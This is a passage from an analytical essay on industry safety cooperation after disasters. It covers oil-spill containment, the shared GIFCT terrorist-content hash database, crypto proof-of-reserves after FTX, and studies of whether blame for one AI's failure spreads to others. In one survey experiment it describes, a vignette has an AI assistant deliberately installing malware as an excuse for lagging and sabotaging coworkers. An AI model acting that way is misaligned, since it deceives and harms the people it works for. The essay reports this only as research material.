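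Many smaller producers worried about the cost and joined a rival scheme run by Helix, a contractor that had worked on BP's spill. Helix offered less capacity at a lower price. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Cooperative Containment Groups* lists 13 members of the Helix scheme.

The companies resisted an INPO of their own, but they had good reason to pay for containment. The government had given the lack of containment equipment as a reason for the moratorium, and the industry wanted to drill again. In October 2010, *The Marine Well Containment System* (Guillory, 2010) presented the project as matching what the administration and Congress expected before drilling resumed. ExxonMobil says that approving the system allowed regulators to issue new permits. The firm in the worked example refused a safety practice because it would have left the firm $3 million a year worse off, but it would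 have accepted the practice in return for a permit worth more than that.

Free riding was also easier to prevent. The Marine Well Containment Company charges non-members a fee for each well its equipment covers, so a company that needs access to containment equipment to get a permit has to pay somebody for it. One system can stand by for many wells, which makes sharing much cheaper than ten companies each buying their own. A company could also contribute money without letting competitors inspect its rigs or criticise its managers.

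Containment limits the damage from a blowout but does not prevent one. When the companies announced the plan, Representative Edward Markey called it a positive step but said that they must also invest in preventing fatal blowouts, according to Claims Journal's *Big Oil Companies Plan $1 Billion Gulf Containment Project* (2010). The Oil Spill Commission said that neither system could contain a spill like the one at the Ixtoc well in 1979, where the rig collapsed on top of the well. It also feared that the companies would lose interest. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in 1989, the industry promised significant money for research on spill response, partly through another joint non-profit, but soon forgot the promise.

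## Social media platforms after Christchurch: the shared database of terrorist content

Unlike the oil companies, the big social media platforms had a joint safety system before the disaster most closely associated with it, the Christchurch attack. On 5 December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Big Social Media Companies Team Up to Combat Terrorist Content*). The following June, they set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) to work together more broadly.

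On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the murders live on Facebook. After the attack the companies widened the database and turned GIFCT from a consortium they managed themselves into an independent non-profit.

### How the fingerprints work

The fingerprint, called a hash, is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file. The same program always produces the same hash from the same file, so two companies can find out that they hold the same video by comparing hashes, without sharing the video or any information about who posted it.

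An exact, or cryptographic, hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. It almost never flags the wrong file, but anybody can evade it by trimming a second off the video. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified example. A program turns a picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. Each square gets a 1 or a 0 depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average square. These digits form the hash, such as 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

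To compare two pictures, a platform measures the distance *d* between their hashes, which in this simple case could be the share of digits that differ. It counts the pictures as a match if

*d*(*h*₁, *h*₂) ≤ *ε*,

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the two hashes and *ε* is a threshold the platform chooses. If saving a picture at lower quality flips one digit of the 25, the distance is 0.04, and a threshold of 0.1 catches the copy. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures that happen to be light and dark in the same places. Cropping a picture moves it relative to the grid and can change many digits at once, so one video may need many hashes.

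If YouTube removes a recruitment video, it can add the video's hash to the database, with labels for the group that made the video and the kind of content. Pinterest can then check its own files against the database and find the same video before any user complains. GIFCT does not tell Pinterest what to do next, because members have different rules about what they allow.

### What changed after the attack

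Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video in the first 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million of them at upload, according to *Fighting Terror with Tech*, a history by two of GIFCT's senior staff (Fink and Saltman, 2025). The other 300,000 or so, one in five, got onto the site before Facebook removed them. These figures don't include copies that Facebook missed. YouTube was receiving about one copy a second just after the attack. Within 48 hours the shared database held hashes for more than 800 visibly different versions.

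None of these hashes would have qualified under the database's existing rules, which let members add only material from people and groups on a United Nations sanctions list covering al-Qaeda and ISIS. The Christchurch attacker had no connection to either group. The companies now accepted material based on either who had made it or what it showed. In later years they added attackers' manifestos and links to terrorist material on other sites.

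Governments also intervened through the Christchurch Call, a joint commitment with companies, led by New Zealand and France, to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. The companies worked with governments to draw up a nine-point plan, with some steps for each company to take alone and others for all of them to take together. That September New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, announced at the United Nations that GIFCT would become independent. The new organisation took over vetting applicants, which Fink and Saltman thought it could do more consistently than the applicants' competitors could. Nuclear operators, by contrast, had lent each other their inspectors.

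Smaller companies needed software as well as hashes. In 2019, Facebook released two of its perceptual hashing programs for anyone to use (*Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*).

### The incident procedure, and Buffalo

GIFCT also runs a procedure for the first hours after an attack. It alerts members through a central channel and assigns the incident one of three levels, based on how serious its online element is. At the lowest level, members only exchange information, while at the two higher levels they also add hashes of the attacker's material to the database. After the most serious incidents, GIFCT holds a debriefing with governments and civil society groups. It used the highest level eight times between 2019 and 2024, each time after an attacker had livestreamed.

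One of these was the attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, on 14 May 2022. Twitch said it cut off the live broadcast less than two minutes after the violence started, and GIFCT activated the procedure the same day. But the New York Times reported that a copy on Streamable, a smaller video site, drew more than three million views before the site took it down, and that people shared links to it on Facebook and Twitter. Comparing uploaded videos with a list of hashes doesn't detect links to videos on other sites. Streamable did not join GIFCT until 2024.

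By the end of 2024 the database contained roughly 47,000 hashes from Buffalo and 92,000 from Christchurch, calculated from percentages in GIFCT's report for that year (GIFCT, 2025). The counts reflect people's repeated re-editing of the videos, and members can also hash one version with several programs. They don't measure how many people the database kept from seeing the attacks. As happened after the Buffalo attack, a video can still get millions of views on a site outside the system even when the first platform acts quickly.

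GIFCT activated the procedure seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, according to its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Its *News & Updates* lists six more activations between 14 September and 21 October 2026, in places including Zagreb and Kuching. The increase may partly reflect GIFCT's 2025 revision of the procedure, so it is weak evidence that attacks of this kind have become more common.

### What members must do, and what it costs them

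To join, a company must publicly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity on its service and be able to act on reports and hear appeals. It must also publish regular transparency reports, publicly commit to respecting human rights and support civil society groups that work against extremism. The last condition, a "desire to explore new technical solutions", would be easy to meet. Companies that want to use the database must sign a further agreement and follow a code of conduct, but they don't have to remove content that matches an entry in the database.

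Membership rose from four companies to 33 by the end of 2024. GIFCT's *2025 Annual Member Forum* gives a figure of 39 for late 2025. TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic joined that year. At the end of 2024, two dozen services, including Facebook and the file host MEGA, were using the database or connecting to it. The database then held about 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, of which 330,000 were images and nearly all the rest were videos.

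Companies that want to join may improve their practices to meet these criteria. While applying in 2024, four platforms published their first transparency reports and two tightened their policies on terrorism. But a platform that doesn't care about terrorist content has little reason to apply. The chair of GIFCT's advisory committee wrote that the organisation still needed to find ways to engage platforms "at higher risk and with less interest in regulation".

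GIFCT's members gave it $3.2 million in 2024 through voluntary contributions, with suggested amounts based on each company's revenue. It spent $3.3 million, including only about $184,000 on the incident procedure and the database. INPO has fewer members but a budget more than 30 times as large as GIFCT's. The GIFCT figures exclude what companies spend on their own engineers and reviewers, which is probably more. Thorley (2023) notes in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* that perceptual hashes take more computing resources to produce, store and use than exact ones, and that smaller companies sometimes lack access to new technology.

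Even so, sharing hashes is much easier for a firm to justify than the safety practice in the worked example, which cost a firm 8 and returned 5. A company that has already removed a video gives up almost nothing by sharing its hash, and in exchange it can search for hundreds of thousands of items that others have found. A member that uses the hashes without adding any does the others no harm. The database could work reasonably well even among companies with no shared reputation, so its success is weak evidence about whether shared reputation can get firms to adopt a costly safety practice.

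### X and the lack of penalties

Twitter helped found GIFCT and sat on its governing committee. After Elon Musk bought the company and renamed it X, its seat caused unrest within GIFCT, Israel Hayom (2024) reported that August. According to a Sunday Times story summarised in BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk’s X membership threatens its credibility*, members believed that X's seat on the board damaged GIFCT's credibility because X was carrying posts by Hamas.

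By July 2025 the board consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube. GIFCT's report doesn't explain how X lost its seat, and it mentions no expulsion or other penalty. It still lists X among the services that use or connect to the database. For 2026 the members elected Discord and Twitch to two additional seats.

The complaint about X resembles what happened to the chemical makers, who found that they had to protect the reputation of their safety programme as well as their own. But expulsion would create a problem for GIFCT that it didn't create for the chemical makers. A careless platform cut off from the database would find less terrorist material, and people would share links to what it missed on other platforms. Removing a company from the board protects GIFCT's name and leaves the company with access to the database, but it's a mild penalty for a company that doesn't value the seat.

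### When everyone copies the same mistake

A shared database can spread one company's errors to other platforms. If one company wrongly labels a witness's video of a massacre as propaganda, two dozen services can repeat the mistake. If each platform made its own decision, the witness could post the video elsewhere. In a 2020 essay, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek called arrangements like this "content cartels", because platforms act together to remove material without adequate oversight.

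A hash records what a file looks like, not why somebody posted it. A journalist's copy of an ISIS video and a recruiter's copy can have the same hash, so better matching wouldn't tell them apart. About three-quarters of the database's labels for types of behaviour are for the glorification of terrorist acts, a judgement that often depends on context.

Outsiders can't easily check the labels either, because only members have access to the database and the hashes are designed so that nobody can turn them back into pictures. Members delete the original files after a time to comply with privacy law. If the hash stays in the database after that, even the company that added it may have nothing to check it against. Ofcom says one limitation of the technology is the need to trust databases that may be difficult to scrutinise.

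GIFCT replies that adding a hash to the database does not automatically remove any content. Each member decides under its own rules what to do with a match, and members can record in the database that they disagree with a label. GIFCT has also published its criteria for inclusion, checked a sample of the hashes and had researchers from START, a terrorism research consortium, review the system. An advisory committee comments on GIFCT's work. Most of its members come from civil society, but it also includes governments, and the companies still control the board. Thorley, then GIFCT's director of technology, accepted that more work was needed before anyone could properly assess the effect on free expression.

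I think the reply is right about how the database works but too optimistic about how people use it. At the end of 2024, only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback from members, nearly all of it agreement. Free riding does show up here, because checking another company's label takes a reviewer's time and mostly benefits other members. A small platform with few moderators may reasonably trust the label and delete the file, and GIFCT gives no figure for how often that happens. It would help if independent researchers could examine a random sample of new entries while the original files still exist. In October 2026, GIFCT and its board announced changes to how they work with outside groups, which could make such checks easier or harder.

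### Reputation, law and advertisers

The timing suggests that governments did more than public opinion to start the database. The European Commission had been bringing the companies together to discuss terrorist content since December 2015, and Fink and Saltman describe further pressure in 2016 from the United Nations, the G7 and the Five Eyes intelligence allies. Tubefilter (2016) notes that the same four companies had signed a European Union code of conduct in May 2016. Fink and Saltman's account of this pressure is fairly credible because they write as GIFCT staff, and GIFCT has good reason to present itself as the industry's own idea.

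The companies also had a practical reason to cooperate. Recruiters would approach someone on a large open platform and then move the conversation to a smaller one, so no company could follow the whole process alone. According to Fink and Saltman, company staff began comparing notes during coffee breaks at the governments' meetings.

Advertisers probably mattered less at the start. In the best-known boycott over extremist videos, large brands suspended their advertising on YouTube in March 2017. That was three months too late to explain the database, though it may have hastened the creation of GIFCT in June. A boycott of one platform also gives its rivals little reason to help, because the advertisers may move their spending to them.

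Within three weeks of the Christchurch attack, Australia made it a crime for platforms to fail to remove videos of such attacks quickly, with fines of up to 10% of a company's annual turnover. Facebook had carried the broadcast, but the law applied equally to rivals that had not. Public anger over Christchurch helped produce the law, so the effects of reputation and regulation are hard to separate here. Still, the companies' joint commitments followed government pressure in both 2016 and 2019, and I would attribute those commitments mostly to the threat of law.

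## Crypto exchanges after FTX: proof of reserves

A crypto exchange is a company where people trade bitcoin and other digital currencies. Customers usually have to hand over their coins before they can trade, and they depend on the exchange to return them. FTX, one of the largest exchanges and based in the Bahamas, secretly used its customers' deposits for risky investments. The Bank of Canada (2024) says FTX misused about US$8.7 billion. It also says most exchanges operate offshore, outside the rules that protect customers.

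On 6 November 2022 Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, publicly cast doubt on Alameda Research, a trading firm that belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX's customers rushed to withdraw. Binance offered to buy FTX and then backed out, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. According to the Chicago Fed's *A Retrospective on the Crypto Runs of 2022* (2023), customers withdrew $7.8 billion in those six days, or 37% of what FTX owed them, and took out a quarter of their money in a single day. Bankman-Fried said FTX had held enough liquid funds for 24 average days of withdrawals, but those funds covered 80% of withdrawals on the worst day.

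### How the damage reached other exchanges

Bloomberg News' *FTX fiasco sparks billions of dollars of outflows from exchanges* (2022) reported that customers withdrew a net $3.7 billion of bitcoin and $2.5 billion of ether from exchanges between 6 and 13 November. FTX's customers withdrew only about $430 million of bitcoin, so most of the bitcoin must have left other exchanges.

Customers withdrew 21% of their money from the crypto lender Genesis and 12% from another, BlockFi, that month, and both lenders suspended withdrawals. They are poor examples of reputational spillover because their customers had specific reasons to worry. FTX had bailed out BlockFi earlier in the year, and Genesis had about $175 million stuck in an FTX account.

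In mid-December, Binance's customers withdrew $6 billion in three days by the company's own count, though NPR (2022) links this partly to a report about government scrutiny of Binance itself. Binance had also extended its lead over the runner-up, Coinbase, from about seven times its daily trading volume in late October to more than eight times in early December, according to Bloomberg (2022). An exchange could pick up a failed rival's customers, whereas American utilities had gained little business from the accident at Three Mile Island.

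Ding, Ding and Lin (2025), in *From CeFi to DeFi*, traced about 8 million crypto users through public transaction records. Excluding FTX's customers, they compared users who had kept more than half of their assets on exchanges with those who had not. In November 2022, the first group's exchange transactions fell by 22.6% relative to the second group's, but its transactions recovered within three months.

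This looks like category stigma, meaning distrust of a whole class of firms because of what one of them did, but it faded quickly. Customers who distrusted all such companies could have moved to decentralised exchanges, programs that let people trade without giving up control of their coins. Ding and colleagues found that they mostly did not, but Wu (2024) reports that capital did move to them after the collapse. Both findings could be right if a few large holders moved and most small ones stayed.

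Ding and colleagues also surveyed 823 American crypto investors. Explaining why FTX had failed hardly changed where they said they would trade, but explaining how decentralised exchanges work raised the share choosing one by 32 percentage points. Most customers were apparently choosing among companies like FTX, so each company could benefit from looking safer than the others.

### How the proof works

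A proof of reserves compares the coins an exchange holds with the coins it owes its customers. The exchange first shows that it controls its wallets. Anyone can look up how many coins a blockchain address holds, but not who owns it, so the exchange signs a message with each address's secret key. Outsiders can verify the signature without learning the key. A list of addresses without signatures proves much less, because the exchange could list addresses that belong to someone else.

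Next, the exchange adds up its customers' balances. It can do this by showing an outside auditor an anonymous list or by publishing the balances as a Merkle tree, which condenses a long list into one short fingerprint (Jump Crypto, 2022). The tree uses an exact hash, *H*, so altering any balance changes the fingerprint.

Suppose that Ana has 5 coins at an exchange, Ben 3, Chloe 2 and Dev 6. The exchange hashes each customer's identifier and balance:

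*h*₁ = *H*(Ana, 5), *h*₂ = *H*(Ben, 3), *h*₃ = *H*(Chloe, 2), *h*₄ = *H*(Dev, 6).

It then combines the results in pairs and carries the subtotals upwards:

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, 5, *h*₂, 3), subtotal 8

*h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, 2, *h*₄, 6), subtotal 8

root = *H*(*h*₁₂, 8, *h*₃₄, 8), total 16.

The exchange publishes the root and the total. If its wallets hold at least 16 coins, it passes.

Finally, each customer can check that the total includes their balance. The exchange sends Chloe *h*₄ with the balance 6, and *h*₁₂ with the subtotal 8. She computes *h*₃ from her own details, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combines that with *h*₁₂ to get the root. If her result matches the published root, the exchange has counted her 2 coins. She learns that some customer has 6 coins, but not who. With 10 million customers, she would need only 24 steps.

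The method is often weaker in practice. Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026) note in *LPOR* that the trees in common use don't let the public recompute the total, so customers have to trust the exchange or an auditor for that figure. Some exchanges had offered such proofs since Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange, collapsed in 2014. Before FTX fell, *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) had found that several well-known exchanges implemented them incorrectly, which defeated their purpose.

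### How an insolvent exchange can pass

If the exchange has only 10 coins, it can leave Dev out of the tree and publish a total of 10. Ana, Ben and Chloe will all find their balances, and only Dev can discover the omission. If an exchange omits *k* customers and each has a probability *p* of checking, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Kim and colleagues calculate the chance of detecting an exchange that omits 100 of its 10 million customers from its proof of reserves. If one customer in a thousand checks, the chance is under 10%. It rises to 63% if one in a hundred checks, and to 99% if one in twenty does. These checking rates are assumptions, and they think one in a thousand is optimistic for the usual method, which requires customers to run verification scripts. A dishonest exchange could further reduce the chance of detection by omitting accounts that nobody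 has logged into for years.

A proof of reserves can miss a loan even if every customer checks their balance. Suppose an exchange holds 16 coins and its tree correctly lists the 16 coins it owes customers, but it borrowed 6 of the coins it holds. The lender is not a customer, so the tree omits the loan, and the exchange actually owes 22 coins. If customers and the lender share the loss in proportion to what they are owed, customers recover 73% of their coins. If the lender is repaid first, customers recover 10 of their 16 coins. Financial Planning quotes Matt Luongo, a blockchain entrepreneur, who warned after FTX's collapse that nothing in these disclosures rules out debts that rank ahead of customers' deposits.

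The exchange can also borrow coins just for the count. If it has 10 coins of its own, it can borrow 6 in the morning, pass the check, and return them the next day. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) points out that exchanges could lend each other coins for this purpose. Provisions, a scheme described in *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol for Bitcoin Exchanges* (2022), includes an optional test that two exchanges are not claiming the same coins, but the test would not catch a loan from someone outside the scheme. Frequent counts at unpredictable times would make borrowing harder.

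Martin Monperrus, a professor of software technology, argues in *Don't Trust, Verify the Proof-of-Reserves* that proof of reserves could have prevented FTX's collapse. An honest count would have exposed a gap of more than $8 billion. But executives who were misusing deposits might also have falsified the customer list. Regular proofs couldn't have ruled out the fraud, but they might have made it harder, since FTX would have struggled to borrow the missing billions for even one day, let alone every month.

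### Who published, and who checked

The day after Zhao tweeted about publishing proof of reserves, eight other exchanges said they would do the same, according to Fortune (2022). Binance released a list of some of its wallets and holdings on 10 November and promised a full audited report. OKX and Crypto.com put their holdings on public dashboards. Customers still left at first. Blockworks' *Crypto Exchange ‘Proof of Reserves’ Not Calming Investor Fears* reported that the holdings shown on the two dashboards soon fell by a combined $850 million.

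Coinbase responded to the call by saying it already held customers' assets one for one. Because it was listed on an American stock exchange, it also had to publish audited accounts. Customers withdrew a net $546 million from Coinbase in the week of the run on Binance, far less than from Binance, but Coinbase was also a much smaller exchange. Other large holders of bitcoin have continued to resist on-chain proofs. In May 2025 Michael Saylor of Strategy, a listed company that buys and holds bitcoin, called them a "bad idea" and ruled them out on security grounds, according to a news report cited in *The Treasury Proof Ledger* (2025).

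Binance hired the accounting firm Mazars, which issued a report on 7 December. Nine days later Mazars suspended its work for all crypto clients, including KuCoin and Crypto.com. It said the public did not understand how limited the reports were, and that "they do not constitute either an assurance or an audit opinion". Binance said the other firms it had approached, including the Big Four, had refused. It then turned to a system that customers could check for themselves, as Blockworks' *Crypto ‘Proof of Reserves’ Don’t Prove Solvency* describes.

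In March 2023, staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, warned customers to be extremely cautious about proof-of-reserves reports. PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023) lists unseen debts and borrowed coins, the same gaps as in the four-customer example, and adds that the reports give no assurance about a company's internal controls. In the type of engagement Mazars accepted, the exchange's managers decide which procedures the accountant performs. The nuclear operators' inspectors, by contrast, worked to objectives that no single utility could change for its own plant.

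### Whether customers rewarded disclosure

Ding and colleagues offer the best evidence on how customers responded. The table shows the change in monthly transactions per exchange user, relative to crypto users who kept less of their money on exchanges. Before the collapse, exchange users made about 1.9 such transactions a month.

| Period | Exchanges that disclosed reserves | Exchanges that did not |
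|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Later months | +0.33 | −0.59 |

Exchanges that disclosed their reserves lost more activity at first than those that didn't, but then recovered, while the others kept losing it. The difference is large, but disclosure may not have caused all of it, because stronger exchanges may also have been more willing to disclose. Exchanges already in the top three seemed to gain the most market share from disclosure. That result depends on very few companies, and Binance's growth could explain much of it.

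These figures count transactions. They don't show how much money customers left on deposit or whether the exchanges that disclosed reserves were more solvent. Ding and colleagues call reserve disclosure a potentially misleading signal, since it often covers only assets. They say the same of an exchange's size, because FTX had been huge.

### Why nobody had to enforce it

Proofs of reserves spread because each exchange expected to benefit from publishing its own. Zhao proposed an industry recovery fund, but no joint body made exchanges publish their reserves. Unlike the safety practice in the five-firm example, a proof of reserves mostly benefits the exchange that publishes it. If publishing costs an exchange 1 and prevents withdrawals that would have cost it 5, it will publish regardless of what its rivals do. The benefit came quickly because customers could withdraw through an app within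 hours. Each new announcement also made the remaining exchanges look as if they had something to hide.

This was safety differentiation, which means competing by being seen as safer than rivals. Category stigma prompted it, as each exchange wanted to show that it was not another FTX. But eight exchanges made the same promise in a day, so the promise soon distinguished none of them. It also failed Barnett and King's condition that a useful certificate should be too costly for poor performers to obtain, because an insolvent exchange could pass by hiding a loan. Customers rewarded disclosure anyway, which is a reason for caution about AI developers that compete on safety claims their customers can't check.

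Exchanges had little reason to inspect each other's proofs either. Zhao's attack on FTX did more to expose a dangerous rival than any proof had, but Zhao was a competitor who stood to gain, and the attack set off a run on FTX instead of getting its problems fixed.

### Cheap proofs and full audits

Proofs of reserves let exchanges reassure customers without an audit, and some exchanges seem to have blurred the difference. The SEC, the American securities regulator, warns that firms may confuse investors by describing lesser checks as audits. Binance promised a full audited report but ended up offering self-verification. However, it couldn't find a major accounting firm willing to do even a more limited check, so the proof may not have replaced an audit. The more likely harm is that customers who accepted a partial proof put less pressure on exchanges to get a full audit.

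Audits and wallet checks can work together. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* proposes comparing the coins in a company's wallets with the assets on its balance sheet, which also lists its debts. An auditor can look for loans that no blockchain records, and the wallet balances provide a check on what the company told the auditor.

Merkle proofs were still in wide use in 2026, but Kim and colleagues found them too cumbersome for most customers, and their simpler design doesn't stop an exchange from borrowing coins for the day of the check. The law has focused on other safeguards. The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which began to apply to exchanges at the end of 2024, requires them to protect customers' ownership of their coins and bars them from using those coins for their own account, but it does not require a Merkle proof. The American GENIUS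 Act of 2025 provides for monthly reserve reports, examined by a registered accounting firm, but only from issuers of stablecoins, coins designed to keep a fixed value such as one dollar.

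## Whether people blame one AI company or AI in general

After FTX collapsed, customers first pulled back from crypto exchanges in general and later favoured those that had disclosed their reserves. An AI disaster could cause either reaction. Futurism, citing The Economist, reports that AI leaders fear a "Chernobyl-style event" that would taint the whole industry. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, compares the danger to the Hindenburg crash, which he says destroyed worldwide interest in airships.

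After an accident, people may blame someone for the harm, trust the technology less, or switch products, and they can do any one of these without the others.

### Judging all AIs by one

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two online experiments on whether people hold one AI's misconduct against other AIs. In the first, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. Some read that the assistant had deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and had badly disrupted its coworkers' work. The rest read that it had downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely chatbot assistants in general, or human ones, were to do various immoral things.

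In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 participants answered questions about "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The table shows how immorally participants expected each group to behave.

| Group | After neutral conduct | After misconduct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
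| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's misconduct hurt the reputation of chatbots and human assistants alike, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. In the second, Ezal's misconduct hurt the reputation of AIs in general but not of humans in general. Opinion of AIs in general fell about 40% as much as opinion of Ezal. The difference between AIs and humans was clear but fairly small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in answers after allowing for the other factors.

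The "double standard" is a little milder than it sounds, because even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, participants thought AIs less likely to behave immorally than humans. People also know far more about humans than about AIs, so one story should change their opinion of humans less. The AI in these experiments had no named maker, so the results don't show whether Anthropic would suffer for something OpenAI's model did. Participants gave their ratings right after reading the story, and their opinions may have recovered within weeks.

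### Algorithms and brands

Honest mistakes seem to spread in a similar way. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government benefits. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had dropped from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had cut her hours, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make mistakes in the same job in Kentucky.

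The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. In a nationally representative sample that read about a different benefit, the averages were 4.81 and 4.30. Each gap is about 0.35 standard deviations, so if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time.

Everyone in these comparisons read about a failure, so the comparisons alone can't rule out that the gap exists only because people expect more mistakes from algorithms to begin with. The gap persisted, though, when Longoni and colleagues told participants that 35 to 40% of such calculations were wrong anyway. It also shrank from 0.89 points to a statistically insignificant 0.19 when they told participants that states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common. This suggests that people had been treating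 algorithms as more similar to one another than people are.

A careful AI developer could explain how its models differ from a rival's, but this might work less well than it did in the experiment. The experimenters practically told participants not to generalise, and they had nothing to sell. A developer that said the same thing the day after a rival's accident would have an obvious motive, and it might be exaggerating, because frontier developers train their models in broadly similar ways.

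Another of the studies comes closest to testing whether people blame a company or its technology. Longoni and colleagues told 299 people about a benefits scandal involving an algorithm, a person or a brand, and asked how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The average rating was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. So people generalised less from a brand's failure than from an algorithm's, and the gap (0.71 standard deviations) was about twice the gap in the Arkansas study.

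However, participants mostly assumed that people had made the brand's mistake, so the study doesn't show what happens when a well-known company's AI fails, which is both a brand's failure and an algorithm's. A better experiment would describe a failure at one named AI company and then measure trust in another, but researchers don't seem to have published one, even in 2025 or 2026.

### When a failure spreads, and to whom

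These experiments used written stories, but some evidence suggests that people also generalise from their own experience. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research in which people worked with several algorithms on prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use unrelated ones.

Research summarised in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) finds that people assume AI struggles with the same things humans do, so when it fails at something humans find easy, people conclude too readily that it is bad at everything else. An AI company might therefore suffer more from a rival's silly mistake than from a subtle and more dangerous one.

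When a person acts with an AI's help, that person may take most of the blame for any harm. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician failed, participants trusted the technician less but did not measurably lose trust in the AI, though a sample of that size could miss a small loss. Longoni and colleagues found that the extra distrust of algorithms disappeared if a person would make the final decision. AI companies whose products mostly advise professionals may therefore suffer less from each other's failures than companies whose products act alone.

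The damage can also reach other companies that use AI rather than develop it. According to *Spillover Effects in Age of Gen AI* (2026), a 2023 controversy over AI at Sports Illustrated led people to question whether articles at other media outlets were authentic. When Levi Strauss announced that it would use AI-generated models the same year, other fashion brands suffered too. These are only two anecdotes, but they resemble the finding that a chemical accident hurts other companies that use the same chemical.

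### Driverless cars after Uber and Cruise

Driverless cars provide evidence from outside the laboratory, because two companies had serious accidents while a rival, Waymo, was running similar cars.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *YouTube AV 50K* (2018), a collection of comments on videos about autonomous vehicles, scores each comment from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Scores peaked in February, fell sharply in March and rose again before the paper came out that July. This is weak evidence of how much opinion changed, because YouTube commenters are a poor sample of the public and comments about a death will naturally be negative. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, but Waymo opened a paid service in the Phoenix suburbs that December.

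On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi struck her and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) says that at least 100 employees knew about the dragging before dawn, but the company did not point it out to regulators. It showed some officials a video and left them to notice the dragging themselves. Its first reports to the federal safety agency also omitted the dragging.

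On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits. The company stopped operating on public roads for months, dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

California did not suspend Waymo's permits. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that the company was providing 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and 500,000 less than two years later. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That month it also completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California. But its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

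Cruise's accident did not stop Waymo from expanding. Its net effect on Waymo is unclear, because Waymo might have grown faster without it, but Cruise's suspension also removed a competitor in San Francisco. The regulator could act against one company because each held its own permits, whereas the Interior Department's moratorium after Deepwater Horizon applied to many drillers. Cruise had also given officials a reason to distrust it in particular by keeping quiet about the dragging.

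Driverless cars are easier to tell apart than language models. Witnesses to a crash can usually see which company's car it was, but many people use AI models inside other companies' software without knowing who made the models. A regulator can also take one company's cars off one city's streets, but it would be much harder to withdraw a model that customers use all over the world.

### What polls ask about

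Most pollsters ask about AI, or AI companies, as a group. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 American adults, reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*, 73% said AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 39% thought AI was having a negative impact, the highest share since the question was first asked in March. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

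Poll results also depend on the question asked, because someone can like AI and still think companies are developing it recklessly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier.

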